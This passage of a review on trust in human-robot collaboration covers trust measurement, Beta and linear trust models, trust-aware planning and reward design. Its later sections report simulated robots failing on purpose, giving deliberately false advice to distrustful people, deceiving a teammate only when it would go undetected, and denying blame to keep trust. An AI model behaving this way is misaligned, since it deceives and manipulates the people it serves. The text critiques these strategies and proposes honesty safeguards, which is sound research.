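The handover arm can estimate how reliable the sorting robot is by counting its true and false messages. To estimate how much the worker trusts it, the arm has only the worker's answers, movements and bodily signals.

### Asking people

The four questions in Muir's questionnaire cover how far a person can predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, can count on it to do its job, has faith that it will cope with similar situations in future, and trusts it overall. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people answer on a seven-point scale and averaged the four answers into one score. The average can hide specific doubts. A worker who answers 6, 6, 2 and 4 scores 4.5, and so does one who answers 4, 5, 4 and 5, but only the first seriously doubts that the robot will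 cope with similar situations in future.

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that questionnaires interrupt the task, so researchers use them infrequently and miss changes in trust between them. Asking afterwards avoids the interruption but depends on memory. A quicker method is to ask people only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. At the bench, the person could press one of three buttons beside the tray, though the record would show changes in trust but not its absolute level.

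Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often measured trust with questions they had written themselves. Among the robot studies in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, 26.5% used custom questions and 20.6% used validated scales. A trust score of 5 from one laboratory may therefore mean something different from a 5 from another.

### Watching people

A robot can record interventions without interrupting anyone. Stopping the arm or taking over its task suggests distrust, but people also take over because they are confident in their own skill, so an expert may intervene more often than a novice who trusts the arm equally. Leaving the arm alone does not prove trust either, since people can rely on a machine they do not trust, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes. Interventions also can't indicate trust before the arm has offered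 its first bracket, because the worker has had nothing to accept or refuse.

Reaction time is an ambiguous measure of trust. According to Kohn and colleagues, people who decide quickly to follow a machine's advice probably trust it, but people who trust a machine too much respond slowly to its alarms because they don't expect any.

People tend to watch a robot's gripper less as they gain confidence in the robot, so gaze is another clue to trust. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) combined gaze with other signals while a robot arm helped people mix chemicals. They estimated gaze from head direction, and also measured how far people moved, how soon they reacted and how well their hand speed matched the robot's. Movement is hard to interpret alone, because some earlier studies linked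 it to discomfort while others found that people who lack confidence in a robot freeze. The researchers therefore used a learning algorithm to determine how each signal related to trust.

The study's best classifier predicted which of two robot motions participants chose as better at promoting trust, and it was right 84% of the time. The motions differed in duration, distance from the body and height near the head. These choices don't show how much participants trusted the robot, because someone who trusts neither motion can still prefer one. The classifier also received measurements of the robot's motion, such as its smoothness, so its accuracy does not come from human behaviour alone.

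Physiological signals change continuously and can be measured without asking the person anything. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance, a sign of lower arousal, goes with higher trust in automation. However, Kohn and colleagues list skin conductance and heart rate as reflecting both trust and perceived risk. Tightening a stiff bolt at the bench would also raise the worker's heart rate. *PPTP* (2025) predicts trust from such signals while a person and a robot build with blocks, but notes that there is no standard way to convert the signals into a level of trust.

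For the handover arm, it makes sense to record every intervention and ask a short question at natural breaks. Gaze and heart rate can then help show when trust may have changed.

### Counting successes and failures

Between questions, the robot needs a model of how trust changes. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust as a *Beta distribution*, a probability distribution over values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two positive numbers determine its shape. The first, α, grows with good experiences and the second, β, with bad ones. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, give the update as

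$$ (\alpha_{n+1},\,\beta_{n+1})=\bigl(\alpha_n+w^{s}p_n,\ \ \beta_n+w^{f}(1-p_n)\bigr), \qquad \text{mean trust}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} $$

Here p_n is 1 if the robot succeeds at task n and 0 if it fails, and the weights w^s and w^f set how much a success and a failure count for this person. The reputation score for robots in the previous section is the special case in which α and β start at 1 and both weights are 1. An earlier statement of the rule, in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), appears to reverse success and failure, so that, as printed, every success would lower trust.

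Suppose the worker starts with α = 5 and β = 5, so mean trust is 0.5. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 2 to β. Three successful handovers raise α to 8 and mean trust to 8/13, or about 0.62. The arm then drops a bracket, which raises β to 7 and lowers mean trust to 8/15, or about 0.53. This one failure reverses about 70% of the gain from the three successes.

Trust settles down as the counts grow, because each new event is a smaller share of the total. If the robot succeeds with probability r, mean trust approaches

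$$ \frac{r\,w^{s}}{r\,w^{s}+(1-r)\,w^{f}} $$

If the arm succeeds 90% of the time, this worker's trust would settle at about 0.82 rather than 0.9, because the worker gives failures double weight.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials and reported their trust after each one. The drones detected threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. The typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than with earlier models. Guo and Yang also found three patterns of trust, and called the people who showed them Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. A new person must still report their trust during a training session, because the model learns that person's weights from these reports and from data on previous users.

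### A linear model of trust

Chen and colleagues used a *linear Gaussian model*, in which the next level of trust depends on the present level and on the latest outcome:

$$ \theta_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(a_e\,\theta_t+b_e,\ \sigma_e\bigr) $$

Here θ is trust on Muir's scale from 1 to 7, and e is the outcome, such as "the robot picked up the glass" or "the person intervened". Each outcome has its own a and b. The new trust varies around the predicted value with standard deviation σ_e. A second equation treats the questionnaire score as θ plus random error, so that one careless answer isn't taken as a real change in trust.

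In an invented example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 for a success, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 for a failure. A success raises trust from 3 to 3.4 on average, but from 6 only to 6.1. A failure lowers it from 3 to 2.2, and from 6 to 4.0. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in answers from 222 people online, with failures lowering trust more when it was high and successes raising it more when it was low.

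Only the linear model depends on the order of events. In the Beta model, three successes and a failure lead to 8/15 in any order. In the linear model, a person whose trust starts at 5 ends at about 3.5 after a success and then a failure, but at about 3.8 if the failure comes first. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures led to much lower trust than late ones. Neither model, at least with these numbers, predicts lower final trust when a failure comes early. Both may therefore predict that trust recovers too quickly if the arm drops the first bracket it offers.

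### Planning with hidden trust

A model of trust becomes useful to a robot when it also predicts what the person will do. Chen and colleagues built both into a *trust-POMDP*, a partially observable Markov decision process in which trust is part of the hidden state. Their robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or intervene and take the object instead. The team receives these rewards:

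| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To predict an intervention, the model first converts trust into the chance of success, q, that the person expects for that object. It then calculates the probability that the person will let the robot continue:

$$ P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x=q\,r_{\text{success}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{failure}} $$

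Suppose a wary person expects the robot to succeed 60% of the time with any object and a trusting person expects 90%. For the glass, x is −1.8 for the wary person and 1.8 for the trusting one, so they let the robot continue with probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86. For a bottle, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.71. Trust makes a large difference only with the glass because breaking it is much worse than dropping a bottle.

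The robot cannot directly observe which kind of person it is working with, so it keeps a probability for each kind and updates it by Bayes' rule. If it starts at 50% for each, the probability that the person is trusting rises to 86% when the person lets it take the glass, but only to 52% when the person lets it take a bottle. The robot then adjusts the probabilities again for the outcome, since a success will probably have raised the person's trust. In the experiments, the robot tracked seven levels of trust and was not given the questionnaire answers.

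The robot must then choose an action by weighing the immediate reward against how the action will reveal or change the person's trust. Suppose the robot always succeeds. If it reaches for the glass first, a wary person will let it earn 3 × 0.14 ≈ 0.43 points on average. If it clears the other four objects first and this makes the person trusting, the glass is worth 3 × 0.86 ≈ 2.57 points on average. Discounting at 0.99 per step for four steps lowers this only to about 2.47, so waiting is better.

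Chen and colleagues computed this strategy from fitted models instead of having the robot learn it by trial and error. They fitted the trust-POMDP's models of trust and intervention to recorded data, then used the SARSOP algorithm to compute a policy that maps each belief to an action. Reinforcement learning could use the same models as a simulator, but any errors in them would affect the resulting policy.

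### Two experiments at a table

Chen and colleagues compared this policy with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. In the online experiment, 201 people watched videos of the robot and chose whether to intervene. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real robot, ten under each policy. The trust-POMDP earned significantly more reward in both experiments. Under the trust-POMDP, online participants intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real robot, nobody under this policy intervened for the can, and people intervened 71% less often for the glass.

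But the robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary and lost points. The results show that the policy reduced unnecessary interventions, but not that it would preserve the necessary ones, which matter more at a bench where the arm might pinch somebody. In simulations of a robot that usually failed with the glass, the planner sometimes made the robot fail on purpose with the bottles so that people would intervene later.

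Average trust also did not differ significantly between the two policies. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more, which would have helped the robot that began with the glass whenever people let it continue. The trust-POMDP could still have worked as intended, because it needs high trust only when it reaches for the glass, and by then it had already cleared the bottles. But people may have intervened less at the end for another reason, such as losing interest. A third group, with a robot that always took the objects in order of increasing risk, would have shown whether estimating trust adds anything to that simple rule.

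The evidence that trust predicts interventions is also modest. The model with trust fitted the online data only slightly better than one without it, with log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40, and it has at least three more parameters. If both log-likelihoods were computed on the data used for fitting, the Akaike criterion, a standard correction that subtracts one from the log-likelihood for each parameter, would cancel almost all of the 3.03 difference.

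For the handover arm, the experiments support starting a new worker on light plastic clips and moving on to heavy brackets later. This takes little effort, and the arm does not need a model of trust to do it. If the arm does estimate trust, a high estimate should never be a reason to relax the physical limits, and neither should a worker's comfort.

### Where modelling stands

Of the 101 papers reviewed by Vinanzi and colleagues, 55 tested their models only in simulation and 30 only on physical robots. The most common models were deterministic, typically a weighted sum of factors such as success rate and speed. Most researchers compared their robot with the same robot without a trust model, and only two papers compared it with other published methods. The field has no agreed measures or baselines, so nobody can say which model predicts trust best.

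The review ends with papers from 2023. More recently, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, modelled trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. In an online simulation of a hospital, people decided 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, and after each failure it displayed one of four kinds of message. From the choices of 16 participants, the researchers estimated how each event changed trust:

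| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial of blame | 88% | 0% |

People in the high state sent the robot alone at least 91% of the time, compared with about half the time in the low state. The researchers report that these estimates correspond to the trust ratings participants gave after each trial.

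The scoring is a reason to interpret the results cautiously. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot always earned 30. At a success rate of 75%, sending the robot alone earned 12.5 points on average, so participants would have scored better by always steering. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match the score from steering. People who kept sending it alone may have overtrusted it or simply disliked steering. In the model, steering the robot once also moves a person from high to low trust 86% of the time, although they have learned nothing new about how well it works alone. The hidden state may therefore partly reflect recent choices.

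Other recent studies show that trust depends on more than whether the robot succeeds or fails. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people trusted a robot more after a planning failure if it showed that it was aware of the failure. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), an in-person pilot study, compared a proactive robot, which offered help unprompted, with one that only answered when asked. People trusted the proactive robot more where communication worked well enough, although their accuracy at the task did not reliably differ. A linear model can treat such events as extra outcomes, for example "failed and acknowledged it", but each one needs its own data.

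How trust changes also depends on the person and the task. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that trust changed differently in delivery tasks and information tasks, and that age and earlier attitudes affected how strongly people reacted. Most of its participants were students, so a factory should measure trust among its own workers before using the study's numbers.

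### Can one number represent trust?

Representing trust as a single number is practical because the number summarises a long history, a robot can estimate it from few observations, and planning with it is manageable. Chen and colleagues chose a single number for reasons like these, but they acknowledge that separate numbers for the robot's different functions could be more accurate.

Trust may differ in kind as well as in its object. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes a division into performance trust (whether a robot is reliable and capable) and moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) presents a questionnaire that covers both and lets people mark an item as "does not fit". Respondents choose this option more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items.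 The moral scale would probably add little for an arm that only passes brackets, but it could matter for a robot that apologises or denies blame.

At the bench, the division by function is more useful. Suppose the arm fetches the right bracket eight times but twice lets go too late. With the same starting values and weights as before, a single score is 13/22, or 0.59, which suggests moderate trust. Separate scores are 0.72 for fetching and 0.36 for letting go. A worker with those attitudes would let the arm choose a bracket but then snatch it from the gripper, and a robot that used only the single score would not predict this.

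The Beta model needs only two more counts to track a second score. Planning becomes harder, because three scores with seven levels each have 343 combinations, instead of the seven for a single score. The worker would also have to answer a separate question about each function, at least until the arm had learned how that person reacts.

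## Putting trust in the reward without encouraging manipulation

A robot that can predict a person's trust can also plan to change it. If the reward covers only the task, the robot will raise or lower trust, whichever earns more reward, and it may do so by deliberately failing or giving bad advice. Adding trust to the reward can prevent some of this behaviour but creates other problems.

### Failing on purpose

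In the table-clearing experiments with people, the robot always succeeded. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that dropped the wine glass 90% of the time. The team scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points if the person lets this robot try, and 0 if the person takes the glass. The team therefore does better if the person distrusts the robot by the time it reaches for the glass.

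At first the simulated robot could choose only the order in which it cleared the objects. It started with the glass, because people were most likely to intervene at the beginning. Chen and colleagues then let it fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot now reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it failed with the bottles on purpose and then reached for the glass. If the person took the can, trust was already low, so the robot had no reason to fail.

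The robot loses at most 0.9 points by failing with three bottles. Ignoring discounting, this raises its expected reward if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass (0.9/7.8). With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged a score of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. But the simulated people behaved as the planner's model predicted, and Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on real people.

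They describe the result as calibrating trust. Lower trust suits the robot's ability with the glass, but the person now underestimates its ability to pick up bottles, which it does well. A model with one number for trust cannot represent this error.

### Advice meant to be disobeyed

In a 2021 simulation by Guo and colleagues, a robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering each one. Gear prevents injury but takes time. With their weights for injury and time, the costs are:

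| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

If the robot estimates a 6% chance of a threat, the expected cost is 50.7 with gear and 12.2 without it, so the honest advice is to go without. Suppose the person's trust is 0.3 and they follow advice 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the person does the other 70% of the time. In the *disuse* model, the person ignores the robot and uses their own judgement. In the *reverse-psychology* model, they do the opposite of its advice.

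With a person who does the opposite, honest advice has an expected cost of 0.3 × 12.2 + 0.7 × 50.7 = 39.1, compared with 23.8 for false advice. A robot rewarded for the task alone therefore gives the false advice and recommends gear. The advice is usually wrong, so trust falls further and the person becomes more likely to do the opposite. For the planner, a person with a trust of 0.1 is about as useful as one with a trust of 0.9. In this simulation, failures also changed trust twice as much as successes, so the robot could lower trust faster than it could raise it. It gave false advice even to some people whose trust was slightly above 0.5.

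Under the disuse model, the robot gave honest advice because a person who ignored it lost the benefit of its better sensors. When the researchers had the planner treat the person's information, rather than the robot's, as accurate, low trust became more valuable than high trust. A robot can therefore gain from being distrusted even if people ignore its advice rather than doing the opposite. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but they did not test whether people respond to robots this way.

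### A trust bonus that fades

Their remedy adds a bonus at site k whenever the robot's action raises trust:

$$ R_k = R_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda_k\,\mathbb{1}[\text{trust rises}], \qquad \lambda_k=\frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}} $$

The bonus is worth 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last. This gives the robot a reason to earn trust early, when it has many sites left where that trust is useful, and lets it concentrate on the task later.

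In this simulation, trust rises whenever the advice matches what is inside the site, so the bonus rewards correct advice. In the example above, honest advice is correct 94% of the time and false advice 6%. At the first site, honest advice therefore earns 0.88 × 30.2 = 26.6 points more in bonus than false advice, which is more than the 15.4 points that false advice saves. By the third site, the difference in bonus has shrunk to 12.8 points and is no longer enough by itself to favor honest advice. With one site left, the robot still gave false advice to people who distrusted it.

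The table shows the average task score and final trust over 10,000 simulated missions for a robot that has accurate sensors and assumes reverse psychology.

| Starting trust | What the person does when not following advice | Task reward only | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | The opposite | −798, 0.60 | −801, 0.63 |
| 0.67 | Uses own judgement | −716, 0.60 | −698, 0.63 |
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768, 0.22 | −833, 0.35 |
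| 0.33 | Uses own judgement | −809, 0.22 | −763, 0.35 |

The bonus lowers the score substantially, by 65 points, only when the person starts out distrustful and does the opposite of what the robot advises. If that person uses their own judgement instead, contrary to the robot's assumption, the bonus raises the score by 46 points. An engineer who is unsure how people respond to advice they distrust therefore has a practical as well as an ethical reason to favour honesty.

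### Potential-based shaping

Guo and colleagues gave no rule for choosing the size of the bonus or how fast it should fade. In 2023, Guo and colleagues proposed a trust reward with a limit on how much task reward it can cost. It uses *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 to speed up learning. The engineer defines a potential Φ, a number for each state that is higher when trust is higher. At each round the robot receives an extra reward of

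$$ F_n=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{n+1})-\Phi(s_n) $$

Over two rounds, the discounted extra reward is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]. The terms with Φ(s₂) cancel and leave γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁). The same happens over N rounds:

$$ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma^{n-1}F_n=\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_{N+1})-\Phi(s_1) $$

Only the first and last potentials remain, so the robot earns nothing extra by losing trust and winning it back. With a bonus for every rise in trust, it could earn extra this way.

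To find the largest possible loss, let π* be the best policy for the task alone and π′ the best policy once the extra reward is included. V is the expected task return. Since π′ is best on the combined reward, and Φ(s₁) is the same for both,

$$ V(\pi')+\gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]\ \ge\ V(\pi^*)+\gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})] $$

Rearranging gives the bound:

$$ V(\pi^*)-V(\pi')\ \le\ \gamma^N\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]\bigr) $$

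If the final potentials differ by at most 10, the discount factor is 0.95 and there are 20 rounds, the loss is at most 0.95²⁰ × 10, or about 3.6 points. With 100 rounds, it is at most 0.06 points.

This guarantee also limits how much the trust reward can improve the robot's behaviour. If the best policy for the task is manipulative, a policy that does almost as well on the task may have to be manipulative too. For example, if honest advice would lower the total return by 15 points, a trust reward that can lower it by at most 3.6 cannot make the robot honest. The proof assumes that the engineer finds the exact best policy for the combined reward, which training a neural network does not ensure.

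Guo and colleagues showed this trade-off in simulations of the search mission, with people who do the opposite of the robot's advice when they distrust it. With the maximum loss set to 0, the robot reversed its advice once trust fell below about half. At 30, it gave honest advice in more cases, and at 300 in most cases. A loss of 300 would be large, because penalties in the earlier missions came to about 50 points per site. At this simulation's discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to about 400 over 15 sites and to no more than about 500 over any number of sites. The actual loss may be well below the maximum.

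They also describe a version that rewards the robot for moving trust towards a chosen level, which could be set to match the robot's real ability. But in their model, trust changes only when the robot succeeds or fails, so a robot rewarded for lowering excessive trust could do so only by failing.

### Deception that nobody detects

A robot can also maintain trust by deceiving people only when they will not find out. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates the card game Cheat, in which players lay cards face down and may lie about them. A robot advises its teammate whether to challenge an opponent. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating, but the teammate is unaware that the robot knows.

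"ToM" stands for *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe. Here it means that the robot estimates how reliable its teammate thinks it is. The researchers trained three policies on 8,000 recorded games. One was rewarded only for the team's results, one also received a reward for trust at all times, and the theory-of-mind policy received the trust reward only when trust was below 0.5. (The formula and the results agree on this, but a sentence below the formula states the reverse.)

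Accuracy is the share of decisions in which the teammate judged the opponent correctly. The last two columns count how often the robot successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful teammate:

| Policy | Accuracy, low trust | Accuracy, all cases | Opponent cheating | Opponent honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random advice | 0.53 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Team reward only | 0.73 | 0.74 | 3,484 | 454 |
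| Trust reward always | 0.54 | 0.68 | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Theory of mind | 0.42 | 0.63 | 192 | 1,468 |

When the opponent is cheating, successful reverse psychology leads the teammate to challenge, and the cards are turned over, showing that the advice was false. When the opponent is honest, it leads the teammate not to challenge, so the cards stay face down. The theory-of-mind policy almost stopped deceiving its teammate when the deception could be exposed, but deceived it three times as often as the team-reward policy did when the deception would stay hidden.

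Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and performance. For engineers it is a warning, because the robot kept its teammate's trust by hiding the deception. The robot also performed poorly. Its overall accuracy was only two points above that of random advice, and it was less accurate than random advice when trust was low. All the players were simulated.

### Matching the person's values

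Another approach leaves trust out of the reward and changes what the robot tries to achieve. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that a robot has no reason to manipulate a person who shares its values and who relies on their own judgement when they distrust it. In that case, the robot's reward does not need a trust bonus.

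Their robot gives advice in a search mission like the one above, and infers from each decision how much the person cares about health compared with time. Suppose it thinks the person is equally likely to be cautious or hurried. Without advice, cautious people would choose protection 90% of the time and hurried people 20%. At a trust of 0.5, half of each group simply follows the advice. If the robot recommends protection and the person declines, the probability that they are cautious falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. If they accept, it rises only to 61%, because people who trust the robot may accept protection they would not have chosen themselves.

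The first study had 12 participants. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, reported a larger one with 24 students. Each completed three missions on a computer, with up to 25 minutes to search 40 sites, 23 of which contained threats. Meeting a threat without protection cost 5 points of health, and sending an armoured vehicle ahead took about 15 seconds. The order of the strategies varied, and participants did not know which one the robot was using:

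| Strategy | Final trust (0 to 1) | Advice followed (of 40) | Workload (0 to 100) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the person shares its values | 0.33 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 45.9 |
| Learns the person's values but keeps its own | 0.35 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| Adopts the person's values | 0.64 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 51.6 |

Matching values reduced workload and nearly doubled trust. Participants felt they did better with the adaptive robot, but the differences in performance were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same choices whatever the robot advised. The adaptive robot's advice agreed with those choices more often.

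The result shows that people trust a robot that recommends what they already prefer. That trust is useful when the choice is a matter of preference, but dangerous when the person is mistaken. If a worker at the bench values speed over the safety of their fingers, the arm can learn that preference but must still obey the force limits. The comparison also gave the adaptive robot an advantage, at least in the first study, because the other two strategies weighted health and time equally. The researchers expect most people to care more about health, so a robot with a fixed preference for health might have earned much of the same trust.

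In their simulations, however, mismatched values reduced trust mainly when threats were common. When the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was low even though their values matched, because the person judged the robot by outcomes and most of its precautions turned out to be unnecessary.

### Keeping drivers uncertain

A more recent study, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), involves people whose goals conflict with the robot's. Its planner controls an automated car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same driver. If the car always gives way, the driver learns to keep going. In trust mode, the planner makes the car's intention to yield easy to predict. In influence mode, it keeps the driver unsure whether the car will yield, to make the driver more cautious. Adaptive mode switches to influence when fewer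 than 60% of the last five merge attempts succeeded or when the driver seems to expect the car to yield.

If a path's estimated task cost exceeds a threshold, the planner adds a penalty large enough to effectively exclude that path. The planner therefore does not sacrifice merging or collision avoidance for either aim.

Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car through 20 merges in each mode. Median trust on a seven-point scale was 5 in trust mode, 3 in adaptive mode and 2 in influence mode. Adaptive mode made drivers yield about as much as influence mode did, but they found it less comfortable and harder to anticipate than trust mode.

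It is less certain whether the car has to be unpredictable to influence drivers. In simulation, a predictably assertive car had no more influence than one that predictably yielded. But Mun and colleagues had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when the car was predictable, so this result follows largely from that programming. They did not test the predictably assertive car on people. A car that clearly signals when it will merge might get drivers to yield without reducing their trust as much.

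### Should a robot maximise trust?

Rewarding trust helps because it gives the robot some credit for effects that come after the episode ends, such as a worker refusing brackets the next day. In the 2021 simulation, rewarding trust also reduced the damage from a wrong assumption about how people respond to advice.

But maximum trust is the wrong goal for a robot that can fail. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the trust-maximising policy scored worse than the one that lowered trust. Rewarding trust can also encourage evasive behaviour after a failure. In the hospital delivery study by Mangalindan and colleagues, denying blame best preserved high trust, while a long explanation best restored low trust. A robot rewarded for trust would therefore learn to deny blame when people trust it and explain its failures only when they don't.

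The staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* shows that people's reliance on a robot can depend very little on its record. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher steered the robot, which led some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. For several others, the robot stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Once smoke filled the corridor, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door they had entered through, and people still followed it.

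In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. The researchers suggest that it had become an authority figure to people under time pressure. In their earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

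If the robot in the main experiment had been rewarded for being followed, it would have received the maximum reward whether or not it guided people well. The study also casts doubt on making robots fail deliberately to correct overtrust, since the robot's visible failures a few minutes earlier did not stop anyone from following it.

### Aiming for moderate trust

An engineer might instead penalise both too much trust and too little. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) includes such a penalty in a simulated benchmark for robots that receive unsafe commands, such as lifting a crate above the rated load. The robot can comply, refuse in four different styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Its reward combines progress and safety with smaller terms for social effects, one of which penalises trust below 0.6 or above 0.8.

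The model of trust is based on a survey in which 54 people read ten scenarios where a robot was given an unsafe command, then rated the robot's response. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer way. This is good evidence that a justified refusal need not reduce trust. However, all ten commands were clearly risky, so the survey does not show how people react to a needless refusal.

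The researchers trained four versions of the same learning algorithm. Unsafe compliance is the share of risky commands that the robot obeyed with harmful results. The stress tests used unfamiliar simulated users and altered conditions:

| Version | Unsafe compliance | Trust | Unsafe compliance, stress test | Trust, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 0.94 | 9.9% | 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 0.97 | 11.4% | 0.56 |
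| Risky actions blocked | 1.3% | 0.99 | 8.3% | 0.58 |
| Lagrangian limit on harm | 1.5% | 0.97 | 8.9% | 0.46 |

The penalty did not keep trust within the intended band. Trust ended far above the band under normal conditions and below it in the stress tests. Removing the penalty from the standard version made little difference under normal conditions: without it, unsafe compliance was 1.2% and trust was 0.99.

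The target is also questionable. Kuzmenko and Shvai set it to the average trust rating in the survey, which mixes ratings of robots that obeyed dangerous commands with ratings of robots that refused. This average does not depend on how reliable a given robot is, so a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would have the same target as one that succeeds 60% of the time.

### Limiting deception and rewarding disclosure

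Engineers can also target the robot's honesty directly. One way is to treat deception as a cost with a limit of zero. In the search mission, the cost would be 1 whenever the advice differs from the choice that the robot's own estimates favour. A zero limit causes trouble for the Lagrangian method, as it did with the drones, so it is simpler to use a fixed rule that turns the estimate straight into advice and that training cannot change. In the earlier example, this rule loses 15.4 points at that site if the person does the opposite of what the robot advises, but the loss is worth accepting for advice that people can rely on.

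Deliberate failure is harder to define, because a learned policy has no action labelled "fail" and might fail just by gripping a bottle more loosely. The engineer can withhold the trust estimate from the part of the policy that controls the gripper. The engineer can also compare how often the arm drops the same object at different levels of estimated trust. More drops when trust is high would suggest manipulation.

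The other way is to reward the robot for stating its ability accurately. Before each attempt, the robot announces a probability of success q. Afterwards it receives a penalty of (q − y)², where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If its true probability of success is p, the expected penalty is

$$ (q-p)^2+p(1-p) $$

which is smallest when q = p. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time expects a penalty of 0.09 if it announces 90% and 0.10 if it announces certainty. But the second term is zero when the robot always fails. If the same reward also trained the robot's movements, a robot with a 50% success rate could improve its score by failing every time and predicting it correctly. The penalty should therefore train only the announcement.

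Accurately disclosing the robot's success rate would have solved the problem with the wine glass. In Chen and colleagues' model, a person who believes that the robot succeeds only 10% of the time lets it continue with probability 1/(1 + e^7.8), or about 0.0004. The robot would not need to drop any bottles, and the person would still know that it can handle them. The robot arm could not speak, but a small display would have been enough to show the success rate.

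In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) also argue that trust should match a robot's skills, and that the robot should communicate its intentions clearly and interpret people's actions correctly. Their position paper does not test these ideas.

The reward has to depend on whether the statement is accurate, because explanations can persuade people without informing them. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) placed people in a simulated evacuation where a robot's directions differed from the movement of the crowd. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot even when the messages contained no useful information. The refusal benchmark has this weakness because its reward includes a bonus for explaining and its model raises trust after an explained refusal.

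None of these studies compared a trust reward, a rule against deception and a reward for disclosure on the same task with people. For the handover arm, the most defensible choice is to forbid false messages, display the measured success rate for each type of bracket, and use the worker's trust to evaluate the arm but not as part of its reward. Disclosure will not always be enough, since people in the staged fire followed a robot they had been told was broken, so if the arm drops one type of bracket nine times in ten, it should leave that type in the tray.

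## What trials with people have shown

Few of the methods described so far have run on a robot within reach of a real person, and fewer still for longer than a short session. A trial's setting limits what its result can show, so it helps to grade the evidence by setting before comparing numbers.

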